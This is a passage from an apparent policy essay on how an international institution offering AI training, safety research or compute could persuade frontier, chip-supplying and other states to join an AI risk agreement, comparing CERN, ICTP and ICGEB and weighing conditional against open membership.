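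| Can it exclude a state? | it has no members | no, seed is open to non-parties | yes | only partly | yes, but slowly |
| Is it better than the alternatives? | for isolated scientists | for small research systems | for poorer members | for those with no other synchrotron | for nearly everyone |
| Does it avoid spreading danger? | largely | largely | uncertain, the skills are dual-use | largely | largely |
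| Does its funding last? | over 60 years, mainly from Italy | over 50 years, with recent deep cuts | yes so far, with much Italian money | it survives on unpaid dues and gifts | yes, through regular dues |
| Will it suspend a violator? | no membership to suspend | no | no link to the weapons convention | needs all the other members | it cut off Russia |

CERN comes closest to an institution that could bring states into a risk agreement, mainly because nobody else has an accelerator like its largest one. An AI institution would lack this advantage because companies already own bigger computers than it could afford. It would also find it harder to avoid spreading dangerous capabilities, because it would work on the dangerous technology itself. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) is the closest comparison on this point.

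The institutions that help poorer countries most are generally the least able to exclude them, because helping those countries is their purpose. The ICTP's first advisers, for example, wanted it to admit physicists even from states outside the IAEA.

### States that could build frontier AI

Dennis and colleagues count the United States and China as the main frontier AI states, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are also trying to build advanced models. For the United States and China, *b* is small and *c* could be enormous, and they would probably also provide much of the funding.

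A joint institution could still affect their decision by reducing *c*. Each would gain if the other slowed down, but only if it could be confident that the other had done so. Suppose a government loses 40 by slowing down and gains 60 if its rival verifiably does the same. If it thinks the rival is 50% likely to comply, its expected gain is 30, which leaves it 10 worse off overall. If better verification raises that chance to 80%, the expected gain is 48 and the government ends up 8 better off, so it would sign without any inducement. A small laboratory where American and Chinese scientists tested ways of checking each other's data centres might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than a large one that offered both sides compute.

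Dennis and colleagues also discuss whether a country with a commanding lead could offer its competitor a limited share of the benefits as reassurance. The competitor would have less reason to race if losing were less of a disaster. But sharing the technology itself would narrow the gap and might intensify the race, so sharing money or finished products would be safer. Persuading voters to subsidise a strategic rival would also be very hard.

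Countries just behind the leaders are better candidates for an inducement. The United Arab Emirates or France could spend billions on a national frontier model and still fall behind. If an institution gave them dependable access to a good model, they might lose little by giving up their own. But they would want a guarantee that access would continue through a political dispute, and few governments could make such a guarantee credible.

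### States with chips, minerals or votes

Some states matter to an agreement because they control something that frontier developers need. The United States has had to coordinate its chip restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could do a lot to enforce a limit on computation. But restricting supply would mean lost sales, and a place in a training institute would be poor compensation because Dutch universities are already good. Security guarantees or trade would be worth more to the Netherlands.

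Mineral exporters are often poorer and would value training and compute more. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, mines much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. But tantalum goes into phones and cars too, and it passes through many traders. The government could not easily keep it from one AI developer without hurting other buyers, so a promise to withhold it would add little to an agreement.

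Countries that host data centres may be more useful signatories, because a developer who wanted to avoid the rules could rent machines in a state that hadn't signed. To prevent this, the host would only have to make cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs. That is a fairly small burden, and a government might well accept it in return for compute and help in training its own inspectors.

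Most other states would contribute votes and legitimacy. In a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, the G7 countries took part in every major AI governance initiative outside the UN, while 118 countries took part in none. Rules made by a few rich countries are likely to meet resistance elsewhere. If a country with no AI industry would lose 2 on the illustrative scale by accepting restraint, the institution worth 100 could persuade it to accept even if the institution's funding had only a 15% chance of lasting (0.15 × 0.2 × 100 = 3).

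These signatures would do little to slow the leading companies, at least at first. But if dangerous models became much cheaper to build, a state that gave up almost nothing when it promised restraint might find that it was now giving up a lot, and the institution would have to offer more to keep it in the agreement.

Competition between sponsors makes this harder. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits of AI spread. If WAICO offers a government training in Shanghai without asking for restraint, a Western institution that demands restraint has less to bargain with, and the same is true in reverse. Miller cites research on the nuclear trade that found competition among suppliers similarly lowered their export standards. A conditional institution would work best if the main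 sponsors agreed on the conditions, but if the two powers could do that, they would already have settled much of the risk agreement.

### The case for an institution with no conditions

If conditions persuade so few of the states that matter, the founders might do better to drop them. The best argument for this is that a risk agreement needs training to work, and training is only secondarily a reward for signing. A government that can't judge whether a model is dangerous can't enforce a rule against it, even if it signed sincerely. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose relies on public institutes that can test models, and many countries have no such institute and would need people trained to staff one.

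Conditions would also exclude scientists because of government AI policies they didn't choose. Researchers in a state that refuses to sign may be the ones who most need contact with colleagues who take the risks seriously. As with the ICGEB's biologists, excluding them would also make it harder to know what they are working on.

An open institution could also start before states reach an agreement. Dennis and colleagues recommend that sponsors begin with low-risk help, such as internet connections and AI tools for health or farming, which could build trust for more ambitious arrangements. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could otherwise leave out billions of people, most of them in countries that have had little say in its development. They would wait a long time for training if it depended on a treaty between the United States and China.

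Openness gives up some bargaining power, but courses and published methods never provided much of it. A stronger objection is that an open institution could train people who later cause harm. The founders could reduce that risk by choosing the subjects carefully and checking each project and user. These checks would cover what a scientist does with the institution's machines and wouldn't require her government to sign anything.

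Funding is a more serious problem, because governments may pay more for an institution that wins them allies or signatures than for one that admits everybody. Italy has supported the ICTP for six decades without asking visitors' governments for restraint, but it had its own reasons and the sums were small. Large amounts of compute would cost far more and carry more risk. The case for conditions is much stronger for compute, because a sponsor has good reason to ask for inspections before supplying it and can withhold the next year's supply. Founders could open the teaching and safety research to everyone and later offer compute to states that accept inspections.
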